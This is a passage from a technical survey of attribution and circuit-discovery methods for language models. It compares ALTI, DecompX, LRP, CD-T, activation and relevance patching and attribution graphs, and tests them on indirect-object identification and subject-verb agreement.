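before rescaling the scores to sum to 1. Here A gets 3 − 1 = 2 and B gets max(0, 3 − 4) = 0, so A receives everything. That is an improvement if the question is what built the vector. It still hides B's opposition, and like rollout it is the same for every class.

**ALTI-Logit** (Ferrando and colleagues, 2023) connects these shares to a prediction. In GPT-style models, each block makes its own contribution to the logit. ALTI-Logit divides the attention blocks' contributions among the tokens at their input, with attention weights and σ constant, and uses ALTI's matrices to trace those tokens back to the original words. As Arras and colleagues describe it, the result satisfies

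logit = sum of word scores + sum of feed-forward scores

if biases are ignored. Each feed-forward block at the final position keeps its contribution as a lump that the method never passes back to the words. The word scores are therefore incomplete by design, and the gap may be large where feed-forward blocks do much of the work. In tests of grammatical agreement, ALTI-Logit was nonetheless the strongest method on GPT-2, though not on Llama 3.

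### Carrying whole vectors forward

All methods that multiply shares use a single number per token, which can't show which part of the vector the token supplied. Suppose a position holds the vector (3, 1), with the 3 from token A and the 1 from token B. By size, A supplied 75% of it. If the next layer uses only the second entry, everything it passes on comes from B, but multiplying the shares still assigns 75% of it to A.

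DecompX (Modarressi and colleagues, 2023) instead stores one vector for each input token at every position. These vectors always sum to the position's true vector, as β and γ do in contextual decomposition. DecompX carries them through attention, skip connections, normalization, feed-forward blocks and the final classifier, so each token gets a positive or negative share of every logit.

To divide the output of the feed-forward block's activation function g among tokens, DecompX multiplies each token's part of the total input z by g(z)/z. With a ReLU, parts of 3 and −2 give z = 1, and both pass unchanged. Parts of 2 and −3 give z = −1, so both become zero, and the decomposition doesn't show that the negative part caused the zero output.

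Most transformers use smoother functions such as GELU, which multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The rule's multiplier, g(z)/z, is that probability, so it stays between 0 and 1, whereas for a sigmoid it would grow without bound near z = 0. GELU is therefore a signal, z, multiplied by a gate, g(z)/z, and DecompX treats the gate as constant.

When the attention weights, σ and these gates are all held constant, the network is linear for the given input, and a linear function can be split among its inputs in only one way. DecompX and LRP with the identity rule for activation functions must therefore give the same word scores, apart from differences in how they handle biases. DecompX also shows each word's share of every internal vector and every logit, while LRP scores every neuron for one logit. DecompX needs more memory because, for a text of 1,000 tokens,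 it produces a million vectors per layer, or about four billion numbers if each vector has 4,096 entries.

Ali and colleagues tested a slightly different version of LRP, which used the slope of the activation function instead of the ratio. For a ReLU these are equal, but for GELU at z = 1 the slope is 1.08 and the ratio is 0.84. Arras and colleagues note that early versions of LRP for transformers left out this rule, and they credit a 2023 implementation by Eberle and colleagues as the first to cover a complete transformer.

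In word-removal tests, Modarressi and colleagues found DecompX more faithful than the gradient-based and earlier vector-based methods they compared it with. The equivalence suggests that constant-σ LRP with the ratio rule would have done about as well. *DePass* (2025) applies the same approach to newer models and lets the user choose whether the parts represent words, heads or other components, as long as they sum to the true vector.

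| Method | Values | Skip connections | Feed-forward blocks | Scores for each class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | ignored | fixed at half | ignored | no |
| Value-weighted norms, 2021 version | included | measured | ignored | no |
| Gradient-weighted attention | only in gradients | fixed | only in gradients | yes, positive only |
| ALTI | included | measured | ignored | no |
| ALTI-Logit | included | measured | one total per block | yes |
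| DecompX | included | included | included | yes |

CD-T also carries vectors forward, but with two parts instead of one per word. In the earlier version, Hsu and colleagues split a ReLU by averaging over the two orders, as CD does for LSTMs. The later version refers readers to the LSTM and convolutional papers. Those papers use different ReLU rules, so how the later version treats feed-forward blocks is as uncertain as how it treats σ.

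### Methods tied to one architecture

Transformers differ in details that matter little to their users and a great deal to these methods. In GPT-2 and Llama, normalization comes before each block, so the vectors that the blocks add form a plain sum. In BERT, normalization comes after the skip connection:

X′ = LN(X + Attention(X))

Every layer then rescales the contributions of all earlier layers. With constant σ, this only adds more scale factors to track. But if β is normalized alone, each layer inflates a small β again, and the skip connection carries the inflated β forward.

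ALTI-Logit relies on the plain sum. Arras and colleagues declined to adapt it to BERT because that would take a substantial redesign, but they extended it to Llama, which required two changes. Llama replaces layer normalization with RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean and divides by the root mean square of the entries, so the divisor still depends on the whole vector. Llama also uses grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. A shared value receives credit from several heads, but the attribution rule doesn't change.

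ALTI had the opposite limitation, since its formulas covered only BERT-style models. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) had to derive new formulas for Llama and Qwen. LRP adapts more easily because it has a rule for each operation rather than a formula for a whole block, so a model that uses familiar operations in a new order needs no new derivation.

### Credit for a word's position

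Attention by itself ignores word order, so transformers add information about position. BERT and GPT-2 learn a vector P for each position and add it to the word's vector E before the first layer. A user can score the sum E + P as one input, as Ali and colleagues did, or try to score the word and its position separately.

The first normalization already complicates the separation, because it divides by σ, the standard deviation of E + P. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) divides both parts by this shared σ, calls the result approximate for that reason, and leaves the deeper layers to future work. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) uses one typical length for all word vectors in its approximation, so the content part no longer affects the scale of the positional part. For the six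 first-layer heads it studies, the resulting attention patterns closely match the real ones. This may not hold in later layers, where the vectors are much more mixed.

Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting LRP* that LRP for transformers has overlooked position altogether. For models that add a position embedding P to the token embedding E at the start, they divide the score of the sum between E and P in proportion, as for any other sum. They prove that conservation fails if P's share is discarded. This affects only people who score E alone, because the score of E + P already includes P's share.

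Llama and many other recent models instead encode position by rotating each query and key in every layer. The angles are proportional to the token's position, so the match between two tokens depends on the distance between them. Bakish and colleagues treat the rotation as a factor in a product and apply AttnLRP's equal split, so in each layer the position of token i receives half the score of its rotated query and half the score of its rotated key. This can't work with frozen attention, because queries and keys then receive no score to pass on.

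They tested the method on language models by restoring tokens in order of score, much as Ali and colleagues did.

| Scores | Llama 2, movie reviews | Llama 3, multiple choice | Llama 3, next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.779 | 0.365 | 0.559 |
| Position only | 0.771 | 0.374 | 0.557 |
| AttnLRP plus position | 0.796 | 0.377 | 0.562 |

The gains are small but consistent. The middle row is surprising because scores for position alone rank the words about as well as AttnLRP does. Bakish and colleagues conclude that position carries a significant part of the signal.

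The rule's "position" score measures how much a token's queries and keys mattered across all the layers, whether or not the token's place in the sentence had any effect. At position zero, for example, the rotation angle is zero, so the rotation does nothing, yet the rule still assigns the rotation half of the query's and key's scores. The score may well be useful for ranking words, which would explain the results, but it isn't evidence about position. A more direct test would move a word and check whether the logit changes in line with the score.

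The method's gain on movie reviews depends on discarding negative scores as well as on including position. It sums only the positive parts of its scores, layer by layer, so that negative scores in the final layers don't cancel positive ones elsewhere. When Bakish and colleagues removed this step, the result for Llama 2 fell from 0.796 to 0.759, below plain AttnLRP. The step also means that the final scores no longer sum to the logit, even though they prove conservation for the individual rules.

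On image transformers, the combined scores were better than AttnLRP at identifying the patches that mattered least to the model's accuracy. Removing the least relevant patches first left accuracy about 4 points higher than with AttnLRP, averaged over three model sizes. The combined scores were worse at identifying the patches that mattered most in three of six comparisons. They matched the outlines of objects slightly better, but this tests whether the scores look right to people, not whether they reflect what the model used.

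### Cancellation over many layers

As in deep convolutional networks, β and γ can both grow very large over many layers while their sum stays moderate. If β is 10,000 and γ is −9,999, the activation is 1. In the 16-bit format that many models use, both numbers round to the same magnitude and their sum becomes 0, so even the guarantee that β + γ equals the activation fails.

A score of 10,000 for part of an activation of 1 means very little, because a slight change in any earlier rule would change the score by thousands. Rounding is a smaller problem, since a computer can use more digits. Arras and colleagues ran most of their comparisons in double precision and found that precision hardly affected the results, at least for the methods they tested.

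Where β and γ have opposite signs, CD-T can set one of them to zero and give the other their sum. Hsu and colleagues present this as a safeguard against numerical instability and don't specify which part should survive. If the larger one does, 10,000 and −9,999 become 1 and 0, which are at least reasonable magnitudes. But 3 and −2 also become 1 and 0, which discards real information about the opposition between them. CD was invented to show this kind of conflict between a word and its context, as in "not good".

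Hsu and colleagues also found that scores from different layers have different typical sizes, which they attribute to the numerical effects of passing through the network. To compare components, they divide each score by the average size of the scores in its layer. The resulting scores can be ranked, but they lose β's original meaning as an amount of the target's activation. Dividing by the layer average also treats all layers as equally important on average, so a layer that contributes almost nothing will still have components with high scores.

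## Attribution between attention heads and the search for circuits

Contextual decomposition (CD) can start from any part of a network, because its arithmetic doesn't require the source to be a word. Hsu and colleagues use their version of contextual decomposition for transformers (CD-T) to search for circuits, which are subsets of a network's components that each reproduce its behaviour on one task. They start from the output of an attention head and measure how much of it reaches the logits or a later head.

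The best-known circuit performs indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a language model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour by hand in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, and assigned roles to 26 of the 144 heads. "Name mover" heads copy a name to the output, "S-inhibition" heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name, and "negative name movers" make the right answer less likely. The tracing took a lot of work, so researchers have looked for ways to automate it.

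### Patching and its approximations

The usual way to measure a component's effect is **activation patching**, which needs two prompts, such as an IOI sentence and a copy with the names swapped. The researcher runs the model on the original prompt but overwrites one component's activation with its value from the other prompt. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, define the effect of component n as

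effect(n) = L(original prompt, with n set to n_patch) − L(original prompt)

averaged over many pairs of prompts. Here n_patch is the component's activation on the second prompt, and L is usually the difference between the logits of the two names. Every component needs its own run.

**ACDC** (automatic circuit discovery) patches edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. It starts with the whole network and removes an edge if L stays within a set tolerance without it. The remaining edges form the circuit. The search is slow because it takes one forward pass per candidate edge (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, *CircuitKIT*, 2026).

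**Attribution patching** estimates the effect from a gradient instead:

effect(n) ≈ (n_patch − n_original) · ∂L/∂n

Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching every component with two forward passes and one backward pass. Edge attribution patching (EAP) does the same for edges. Both are forms of gradient times input, with the second prompt as the baseline, and they share that method's weaknesses. The variant EAP-IG averages the gradient over a path, as integrated gradients does.

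### How CD-T builds a circuit

CD-T measures how far a head departs from its usual output. If a is the output of the head on the current input and μ is its average output over a set of reference inputs, the starting split is

β = a − μ

γ = μ

For example, if a head usually outputs (2, 2) but here outputs (3, 1), its β is (1, −1). γ also includes everything that other components have added to the token's vector. CD-T then carries β and γ forward to the target, using the split-softmax rule for attention.

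If the target is the model's output, the head's score is the task's own measure computed from β alone, such as β's share of the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". For an internal target t, CD-T compares sizes:

R = ‖β_t‖₁ / ‖γ_t‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. If β_t = (0.6, −0.2) and γ_t = (1, 1), then R = 0.8/2 = 0.4. With several targets, CD-T adds up the ratios.

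The search works backwards from the output:

1. Make the model's output the target.
2. Score every head that comes before the target, and divide each score by the average size of the scores in its layer.
3. Add the highest-scoring heads to the circuit. In the tests, Hsu and colleagues varied the cut-off between the top 1% and the top 10%.
4. Run the circuit with all other heads ablated, which usually means fixed at their average outputs. Remove any head without which the circuit does better, and repeat until no removal helps.
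5. Stop if the circuit performs about as well as the full model, or if the round brought no improvement. Otherwise, make the newly selected heads the targets and return to step 2.

Step 4 follows the published pseudocode, which would discard heads that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers. The paper's text describes a different rule, which removes the heads with the smallest impact and could keep those that work against the right answer.

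CD-T can treat a head as one source or its output at each position in the text as a separate source. Each source requires at most about one forward pass per round, so the computation grows with the number of heads and positions. Attribution patching requires the same number of passes however many components the model has.

### Tests on three tasks

Hsu and colleagues tested CD-T on three tasks whose circuits earlier researchers had found by hand. In the greater-than task, the model should continue a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. In docstring completion, it has to supply the next variable name in the description of a Python function.

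| | IOI | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 small | 4-layer model with attention only |
| Inputs for the search | 25 | 100 | 100 |
| Inputs for evaluation | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Reference inputs for μ | random names | impossible end years | random variable names |
| Share of nodes in the best circuit | 0.4% | 5.5% | 31.3% |

The shares in the last row are not directly comparable because a node is a head at one position for IOI but a whole head for the other two tasks. For those two tasks, 5.5% is about 8 of 144 heads and 31.3% is 10 of 32.

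Hsu and colleagues used ROC AUC to compare CD-T's selections with the hand-found circuits. Here, ROC AUC is the probability that a random head from the circuit ranks above a random head outside it. CD-T averaged 97% over the three tasks and took seconds. EAP was about as fast but did slightly worse on IOI and greater-than. ACDC often took hours and was no better on any task.

CD-T was especially good at finding negative name movers and backup heads. Its ratio ignores sign, so a head that opposes the answer can score as high as one that supports it. Hsu and colleagues also list this lack of sign as a limitation.

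They ran both baselines on whole heads instead of edges, to match CD-T. This probably made EAP look weaker than it is. In the *MIB* benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), attribution patching did far better on edges than on whole components.

Resembling a hand-found circuit is only indirect evidence that a circuit works. **Faithfulness** measures this directly:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

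where m is the task measure, C the circuit, M the full model and ∅ the model with every head ablated. It is 1 if the circuit performs exactly like the model. It can go above 1 if the circuit leaves out heads that hold the model back. When Hsu and colleagues added heads in order of importance, CD-T's circuits reached 1 with fewer heads than EAP's on all three tasks. The hand-found circuits outperformed both at equal size, so CD-T's ranking is still some way from the best available.

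A circuit can also have a high faithfulness score and still make many errors. On the docstring task, the full model scored 3.66, CD-T's circuit 3.24 and the model without heads −2.10, which gives the circuit a faithfulness of 0.93. Hsu and colleagues kept only inputs that the full model got right, but the circuit chose the right variable name for only 57% of them. The circuit found by hand was right for 54%, or 66% with three extra heads. On the greater-than task, CD-T's circuit was right 98.1% of the time, compared with 99.2% for the full model.

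Hsu and colleagues also compared their CD-T circuits with random ones. The CD-T circuits were more faithful than at least 80% of the random circuits, even when the random circuits contained up to about 60% of the model, or 80% for the docstring task. The abstract calls CD-T's circuits "80% more faithful", but the 80% is the share of random circuits they outperformed, not the size of the improvement.

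The result makes it unlikely that the circuit did well by chance, but beating random circuits is a weak test. If a task depends on eight particular heads, a random 60% of all heads will include all eight less than 2% of the time, so a circuit could beat most random ones and still leave out important parts.

The tests of CD-T searched only for attention heads and left all feed-forward layers in place, whereas the circuit found by hand for the greater-than task also leaves out most of those layers. The number of heads to select per round needs tuning, and Hsu and colleagues found no setting that suits every task. They also present CD-T as needing no hand-made examples, yet in all three tests μ came from reference inputs that people had designed for the task.

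### Many circuits for one task

A circuit found by hand may be only one of several good circuits for a task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that ACDC, EAP and a pruning method can each produce several high-quality circuits for the same task, with little overlap between them. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) also found circuits with different structures, but their experiments suggest that these circuits carry out the same computation. In models with more than 70 million parameters, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. They conclude that discovery algorithms find one of a class of valid circuits rather than a unique one.

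Circuits found by hand may also be incomplete. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks GPT-2's heads by how far they depart from a prediction based on average attention. Many heads from earlier circuit studies rank near the top, but so do heads that those studies missed, including some that carry information about position.

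An AUC of 97% therefore shows that CD-T tends to pick out the same components as earlier researchers did. That is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that CD-T found the mechanism, and a low AUC wouldn't prove it wrong. Faithfulness is a better test, though the result depends on what replaces the removed components. Seth and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing only the replacement reversed the ranking of discovery methods.

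### An exact sum, but a conventional split

Hsu and colleagues write that CD-T makes "no approximations", whereas EAP uses a linear estimate. But any rule for dividing an activation into β and γ gives parts that sum exactly to that activation. A stricter requirement is that γ at the target equal the value the target would have if the source head produced its average output. β would then be the exact effect of patching in that average. CD-T doesn't generally meet this requirement.

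Suppose a query of 3 and a key of 4 are multiplied to give an attention logit of 12, ignoring the usual scaling. If the source head's output were set to its average, the query would be 2 and the key would still be 4. The logit would then be 8, so the head's effect is 4.

| | Effect on the attention logit |
|---|---|
| Activation patching (magnitude) | 4 |
| Attribution patching (magnitude) | 1·4 = 4 |
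| CD-T | β_query·β_key = 1·0 = 0 |

Here the "approximate" method is exactly right, and CD-T assigns the whole effect to γ.

In Wang and colleagues' account of the IOI circuit, S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries at the last position, so that the name movers attend less to the repeated name. If the source is a head's output at the last position, earlier positions contain no β, because information in GPT-2 only flows forward through the text. The keys and values of both names therefore belong entirely to γ. Under the published equations, a name mover's β can then contain only what the head copies from the last position to that same position.

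CD-T nevertheless gave the S-inhibition heads high scores when Hsu and colleagues retraced Wang and colleagues' analysis. It seems to have found them through a side effect of their output rather than the redirection of attention that makes them important. That may be enough for finding heads, but the size of a head's score is then a poor guide to what the head does.

Attribution patching fails in some cases, such as when a large change moves a softmax or an activation function to a region with a different slope. Attribution patching and CD-T are both substitutes for patching that require less computation. The only reason CD-T is not called an approximation is that it defines its own quantity, which is not the effect of an intervention.

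### Relevance patching

RelP (relevance patching) is meant to improve the estimate by replacing the gradient ∂L/∂n in the attribution patching formula with LRP's coefficient ρ, the factor by which LRP multiplies an activation to get its score. It requires the same number of passes as attribution patching.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used 100 pairs of IOI prompts to compare both estimates with real activation patching in eight models. The table shows the correlations for four of these models. The token vector is the running sum to which every head and feed-forward block adds its output.

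| Model | Token vector: gradient | RelP | Attention: gradient | RelP | Feed-forward: gradient | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2, 7 billion parameters | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

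The improvement for feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 is very large. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues held the divisor in normalization constant and used LRP's ratio rule for activation functions. They left the attention weights free in these tests, so the improvement does not come from frozen attention. This agrees with Ali and colleagues' finding that constant normalization brought most of the gain for input words. For attention outputs, the plain gradient was already good in most models.

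RelP's correlations were much lower in the largest model, although still better than the gradient's. Only one model of that size was tested, so it's unclear whether size or something particular to Qwen2 is responsible.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used RelP on sparse features, which a separately trained network extracts from a model's activations. These features are usually easier to interpret than single neurons. In Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, about 100 features accounted for most of the performance on a grammatical task, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, and finding them took much less computation.

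### Attribution graphs and nearly constant attention

Attribution graphs, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, also connect features. The method replaces a model's feed-forward layers with a trained substitute made of sparse features and adds error terms to correct the substitute's mistakes. For a given prompt, it holds the attention weights and normalization divisors constant. The remaining paths between features are linear, so the input to each feature splits exactly into contributions from earlier features, tokens, error terms and biases.

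This split is exact only for the frozen model. Like other methods that freeze attention, attribution graphs can't show why a head attended to one token rather than another. Such a graph would omit the main effect of an S-inhibition head on a name mover, as CD-T's β does.

*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* treats only the denominator of the softmax as constant and estimates it from one sample text, so each token's weight can still depend on what the token is. This works for heads that spread their attention widely, because many tokens contribute to the denominator and it changes little from text to text. Six such heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small then give each neuron a weighted sum with one term per token, and the model's weights determine those terms.

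The method, which covers only the first layer, identifies neurons that respond to the general character of a text. One such neuron, which had not been active on the sample text, distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. "Favour" and "colour" contribute positively to it, while "favor" and "color" contribute negatively. Over 1,000 texts, the median correlation between the estimated and true inputs to such neurons was 0.95. The estimates were less accurate for texts with unusual proportions of common words, such as the Bible.

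### Benchmarks without CD-T

Most of these methods come with their own tests, which makes the methods hard to compare. *MIB* tests every method on the same four tasks, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at many circuit sizes and report the area between the resulting curve and the ideal value of 1, so lower scores are better. On IOI in GPT-2 small, attribution patching scored 0.03 on edges and 0.38 on whole components, while random circuits scored 0.75. EAP-IG did best overall.

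Mueller and colleagues did not include CD-T in *MIB*. It would probably be at a disadvantage there, because selecting a head adds all of its outgoing edges to the circuit, and these count towards the circuit's size.

One of their tests uses a model trained to contain a known circuit. EAP-IG recovered the circuit's edges with an AUC of up to 0.81, but patching each edge separately reached only 0.28, below the 0.44 of random scores. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples for this slow method, and that the effects of single edges may not predict the effect of removing many at once. The second explanation would also limit RelP, since Rezaei Jafari and colleagues judge it by its agreement with single-component patching.

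CD-T was also absent from a later competition on the same benchmark. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that combining the scores of several methods worked well, as did discarding edges whose scores changed sign between samples of the data. The second strategy can't work with CD-T's ratio because the ratio has no sign.

### Independent tests and larger models

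Other researchers have tested CD-T only in modified forms. Seth and colleagues wrote their own implementation and let it select feed-forward blocks as well as heads. They compared six methods on IOI in GPT-2 small, with 256 examples for the search and 256 for evaluation. The table shows four of the methods. For one faithfulness column, they replaced activations in the rest of the network with those from the second prompt, and for the other, with zeros.

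| Method | Faithfulness, second prompt | Faithfulness, zeros | Hand-found heads recovered | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 60% | 66 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 60% | 87 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 13% | 3,322 |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0% | 25 |

CD-T was again fast, and its circuit was faithful by both measures. (ACDC did badly partly because every method had to produce a circuit of the same fixed size, which doesn't suit ACDC's search method.) But none of CD-T's top heads belonged to the circuit researchers had found by hand, which seems to contradict the AUC of 97%.

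The contradiction is weaker than it looks because Hsu and colleagues ranked heads only against other heads. Seth and colleagues counted the hand-found heads among each method's top 15 components, which could also include feed-forward blocks. Those blocks took 12 of CD-T's 15 places, leaving only three for heads. Three heads picked at random would miss all 15 of the hand-found heads on Seth and colleagues' list about 72% of the time.

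However, GPT-2 small has exactly 12 feed-forward blocks, so CD-T ranked all of them above nearly every head. The blocks may all matter for IOI, but they may also score high because their outputs are large. In either case, CD-T's scores don't seem a good basis for comparing heads with feed-forward blocks.

Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) provide the evidence from larger models in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, where they used CD-T on Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion. Their main task was classifying the sentiment of Indonesian text, which has no obvious counterpart to swapping two names, so they computed μ from ordinary examples, with equal numbers from each class.

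They also replaced the unsigned ratio, because it can select heads that are irrelevant to the label or work against it. Their score measures how far β points towards the correct label:

R = β · v / ‖v‖₂

where v is the output direction for the correct label minus the average direction for the other labels. The two vectors (0.6, −0.2) and (−0.6, 0.2), which the original ratio can't tell apart, now receive opposite scores.

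The table shows results for Indonesian. The second column gives the share of its accuracy the model kept when only the chosen heads were active, and the third gives the relative drop in accuracy when those heads were ablated. The control groups had the same number of heads.

| Heads | Accuracy kept | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters: circuit, about 63 of 512 heads | 81% | 53% |
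| Random heads outside the circuit | 43% | 14% |
| Heads with negative scores | 39% | 4% |
| 3 billion parameters: circuit, about 53 of 672 heads | 73% | 54% |
| Random heads outside the circuit | 38% | 4% |
| Heads with negative scores | 35% | 31% |

The circuits clearly contain heads that matter, so CD-T's decomposition is useful beyond GPT-2. But the comparison is with other groups of heads, not with EAP or another discovery method, and it tests the new score instead of the original ratio.

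The last row also raises a doubt about the new score. Heads with negative scores should work against the correct label, so ablating them should help or at least do little harm. In the larger model, however, ablating them reduced accuracy by almost a third. Some of these heads may support the answer indirectly, for example by influencing where later heads attend, and CD-T's rule for products would mostly assign such effects to γ.

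## Testing scores on subject–verb agreement in recurrent networks and transformers

In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb is plural because "keys" is plural. The nearer noun, "cabinet", is singular and should have no influence on the verb. Linguists call such a noun an attractor because it can lead both people and language models to choose the wrong verb form. Agreement has become a common test of attribution because we know from grammar which word should determine the verb form, whereas nobody knows exactly how much each word in a movie review should count. A parser can mark the subjects automatically, the sentences don't need to be altered, and the test can be used with any language model.

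### Pointing at the subject

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, trained four kinds of recurrent network to predict whether a verb would be singular or plural from the words before it. When a network predicted correctly, they counted an attribution method as correct if the word it scored highest was the subject.

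They also wanted a test for topic and sentiment classification that didn't rely on human judgments, since a network may use clues that no person would mark. For example, 11 of the 13 appearances of the surname "Kolstad" in a collection of newsgroup posts are in the electronics group, so a classifier probably learns to associate the name with electronics. In their hybrid-document test, they shuffled sentences from many documents, joined them ten at a time and had a network classify each mixture. A method got a hit if the word it scored highest came from a document with the label the network had chosen.

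The table shows the hit rates for LSTMs. LIMSSE is a version of LIME that fits its simple model to the network's outputs on short pieces of the text.

| Method | Hybrid newsgroup posts | Hybrid Yelp reviews | Subject of the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, signal takes all | 79% | 91% | 86% |
| DeepLIFT, signal takes all | 78% | 94% | 85% |
| Cell decomposition | 77% | 92% | 86% |
| Leave-one-out | 60% | 74% | 86% |
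| Integrated gradients | 60% | 85% | 78% |
| Gradient times input | 59% | 81% | 73% |
| LIMSSE | 83% | 93% | 67% |
| Random word | 22% | 70% | 27% |
| Last word before the verb | – | – | 66% |

LIMSSE scored highest on the newsgroup posts, but on agreement it hardly beat always choosing the last word. It uses pieces of text at most six words long, so it can't detect a link between a verb and a distant subject. The last-word score also shows that about two thirds of the sentences were easy, because the subject came directly before the verb.

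Poerner and colleagues concede that the subject isn't always the only clue to the verb's number. In "few if any events in history are", the word "few" already signals a plural. They argue that such exceptions make the absolute hit rates unreliable but leave comparisons between methods valid. That holds only if the exceptions lower every method's score equally, and a method that correctly picks "few" would score lower on this example than one that always picks the subject.

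### A default that belongs to no word

An LSTM can also get the verb right without relying on any particular word. Jumelet and colleagues studied an LSTM language model with two layers of 650 units, trained on Wikipedia. They used generalized contextual decomposition (CD) to recompute the model's choice of verb from the subject's contribution alone, from the contribution of the biases and initial state alone, or from the subject's contribution without any bias products. The table shows how often each version favoured the right verb.

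| Sentences | Full model | Subject | Biases | Subject without biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular subject, no attractor | 100% | 73% | 97% | 70% |
| Plural subject, no attractor | 100% | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| Singular subject, plural attractor | 87% | 90% | 99% | 61% |
| Plural subject, singular attractor | 92% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The biases alone favour the singular verb in almost every sentence with an attractor, whatever the subject. The singular is therefore the default, and the model needs evidence from the subject to choose a plural. Word frequency doesn't explain this default, since the plural forms of the test verbs were over five times as common in the training text as the singular ones. The output layer's bias favours the plural, but the biases in the gates favour the singular. With pronouns, the default was the more common form, "he", which was nearly four times as frequent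 as "she".

Jumelet and colleagues also write that the model strongly prefers plural verbs once they remove the bias products. This was true only of their first calculation, which put the bias first in every order. In the corrected figures above, singular subjects still favour the right verb more often than not, although the default appears in both calculations.

For this LSTM, a faithful method should give singular subjects lower scores than plural ones, but the hit-rate test would count some of those correct scores as errors.

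### Right verbs with the wrong scores

Kersten and colleagues compared a model that adds a single attention head, layer normalization and feed-forward layers to its LSTMs with an LSTM of the same size. They trained one of each on English Wikipedia and one of each on Dutch, and tested them on sentences built from five templates. For each sentence, they checked whether the model preferred the right verb and whether the subject's CD score was higher for the right verb than for the wrong one. The ranges below cover the different templates and attractors.

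| Model | Singular: model right | Singular: subject's score right | Plural: model right | Plural: subject's score right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English LSTM | 44–94% | 91–97% | 52–100% | 13–91% |
| English, with attention | 68–94% | 89–100% | 66–99% | 2–16% |
| Dutch LSTM | 82–99% | 48–90% | 75–100% | 43–92% |
| Dutch, with attention | 43–99% | 58–83% | 84–100% | 21–66% |

The English attention model usually chose the plural verb after a plural subject, yet according to CD, both singular and plural subjects nearly always favoured the singular verb. In simple sentences, 93% of singular subjects and 88% of plural ones had a higher score for the singular verb, so the direction of the score barely depended on the subject's number.

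Kersten and colleagues note the resemblance to the singular default but doubt that a default explains their result, because their models were accurate for both singular and plural. They leave the cause open. Accuracy doesn't rule out a default, however, since the earlier LSTM had one despite being 100% accurate on simple sentences with singular and plural subjects.

The other possible cause is the rules for normalization and softmax. When other words help the attention head find the subject and copy its number to the verb, the softmax rule assigns much of that effect to γ. The normalization rule can inflate a small β, giving one part of β too much weight when later layers combine it with others. This rescaling can't by itself change which verb β favours, because it multiplies β's contribution to both verbs by the same positive number.

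The published results don't establish why the plural scores are poor. The rules for attention and normalization can't fully explain it, because the plain English LSTM has neither component and its plural scores were also poor on some templates. The Dutch attention model used the same rules and did better, so the rules don't always produce poor scores. Chance differences between training runs may also matter. In the LSTM that Jumelet and colleagues studied, plural subjects favoured the right verb at least 98% of the time on three sentence patterns. In the English LSTM of Kersten and colleagues, which had the same design, they did so only 13% to 60% of the time on the same patterns.

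### An experiment to separate the two explanations

Part of the difficulty is that the test records only which verb has the higher score. Suppose the model's preference for the singular verb, measured as a difference in logits, is 3 after a singular subject and −3 after a plural one. Two quite different decompositions would produce the puzzling pattern (the numbers are invented):

| | Singular subject: β | γ | Plural subject: β | γ |
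|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular default inside the subject's score | 7 | −4 | 1 | −4 |
| Subject's number credited to other words | 1 | 2 | 1 | −4 |

In both rows, β favours the singular verb whatever the subject. But the two sentences differ only in the subject, so the subject must cause the whole change of −6. β changes by −6 in the first row but stays the same in the second, so CD fails to capture the subject's effect there.

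The experiment would therefore have three steps:

1. Take pairs of sentences that differ only in the number of the subject, and measure how much of the change in the model's preference appears in β.
2. Test for a default without using CD. Replace the subject's word vector with an average over singular and plural subjects, and see which verb the model prefers.
3. Recompute the scores for the same network with a constant standard deviation in normalization, then with frozen attention, then with both.

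If β captures nearly all of the change and the model gives the singular a higher probability after step 2, the default is real and the scores reflect it. If β captures little and a different rule restores the missing part, the original rule caused the shortfall. The default could be real even if the rule is also flawed. A small shortfall in β would be hard to interpret, because CD assigns some joint effects to γ by design and the model was never trained on averaged word vectors.

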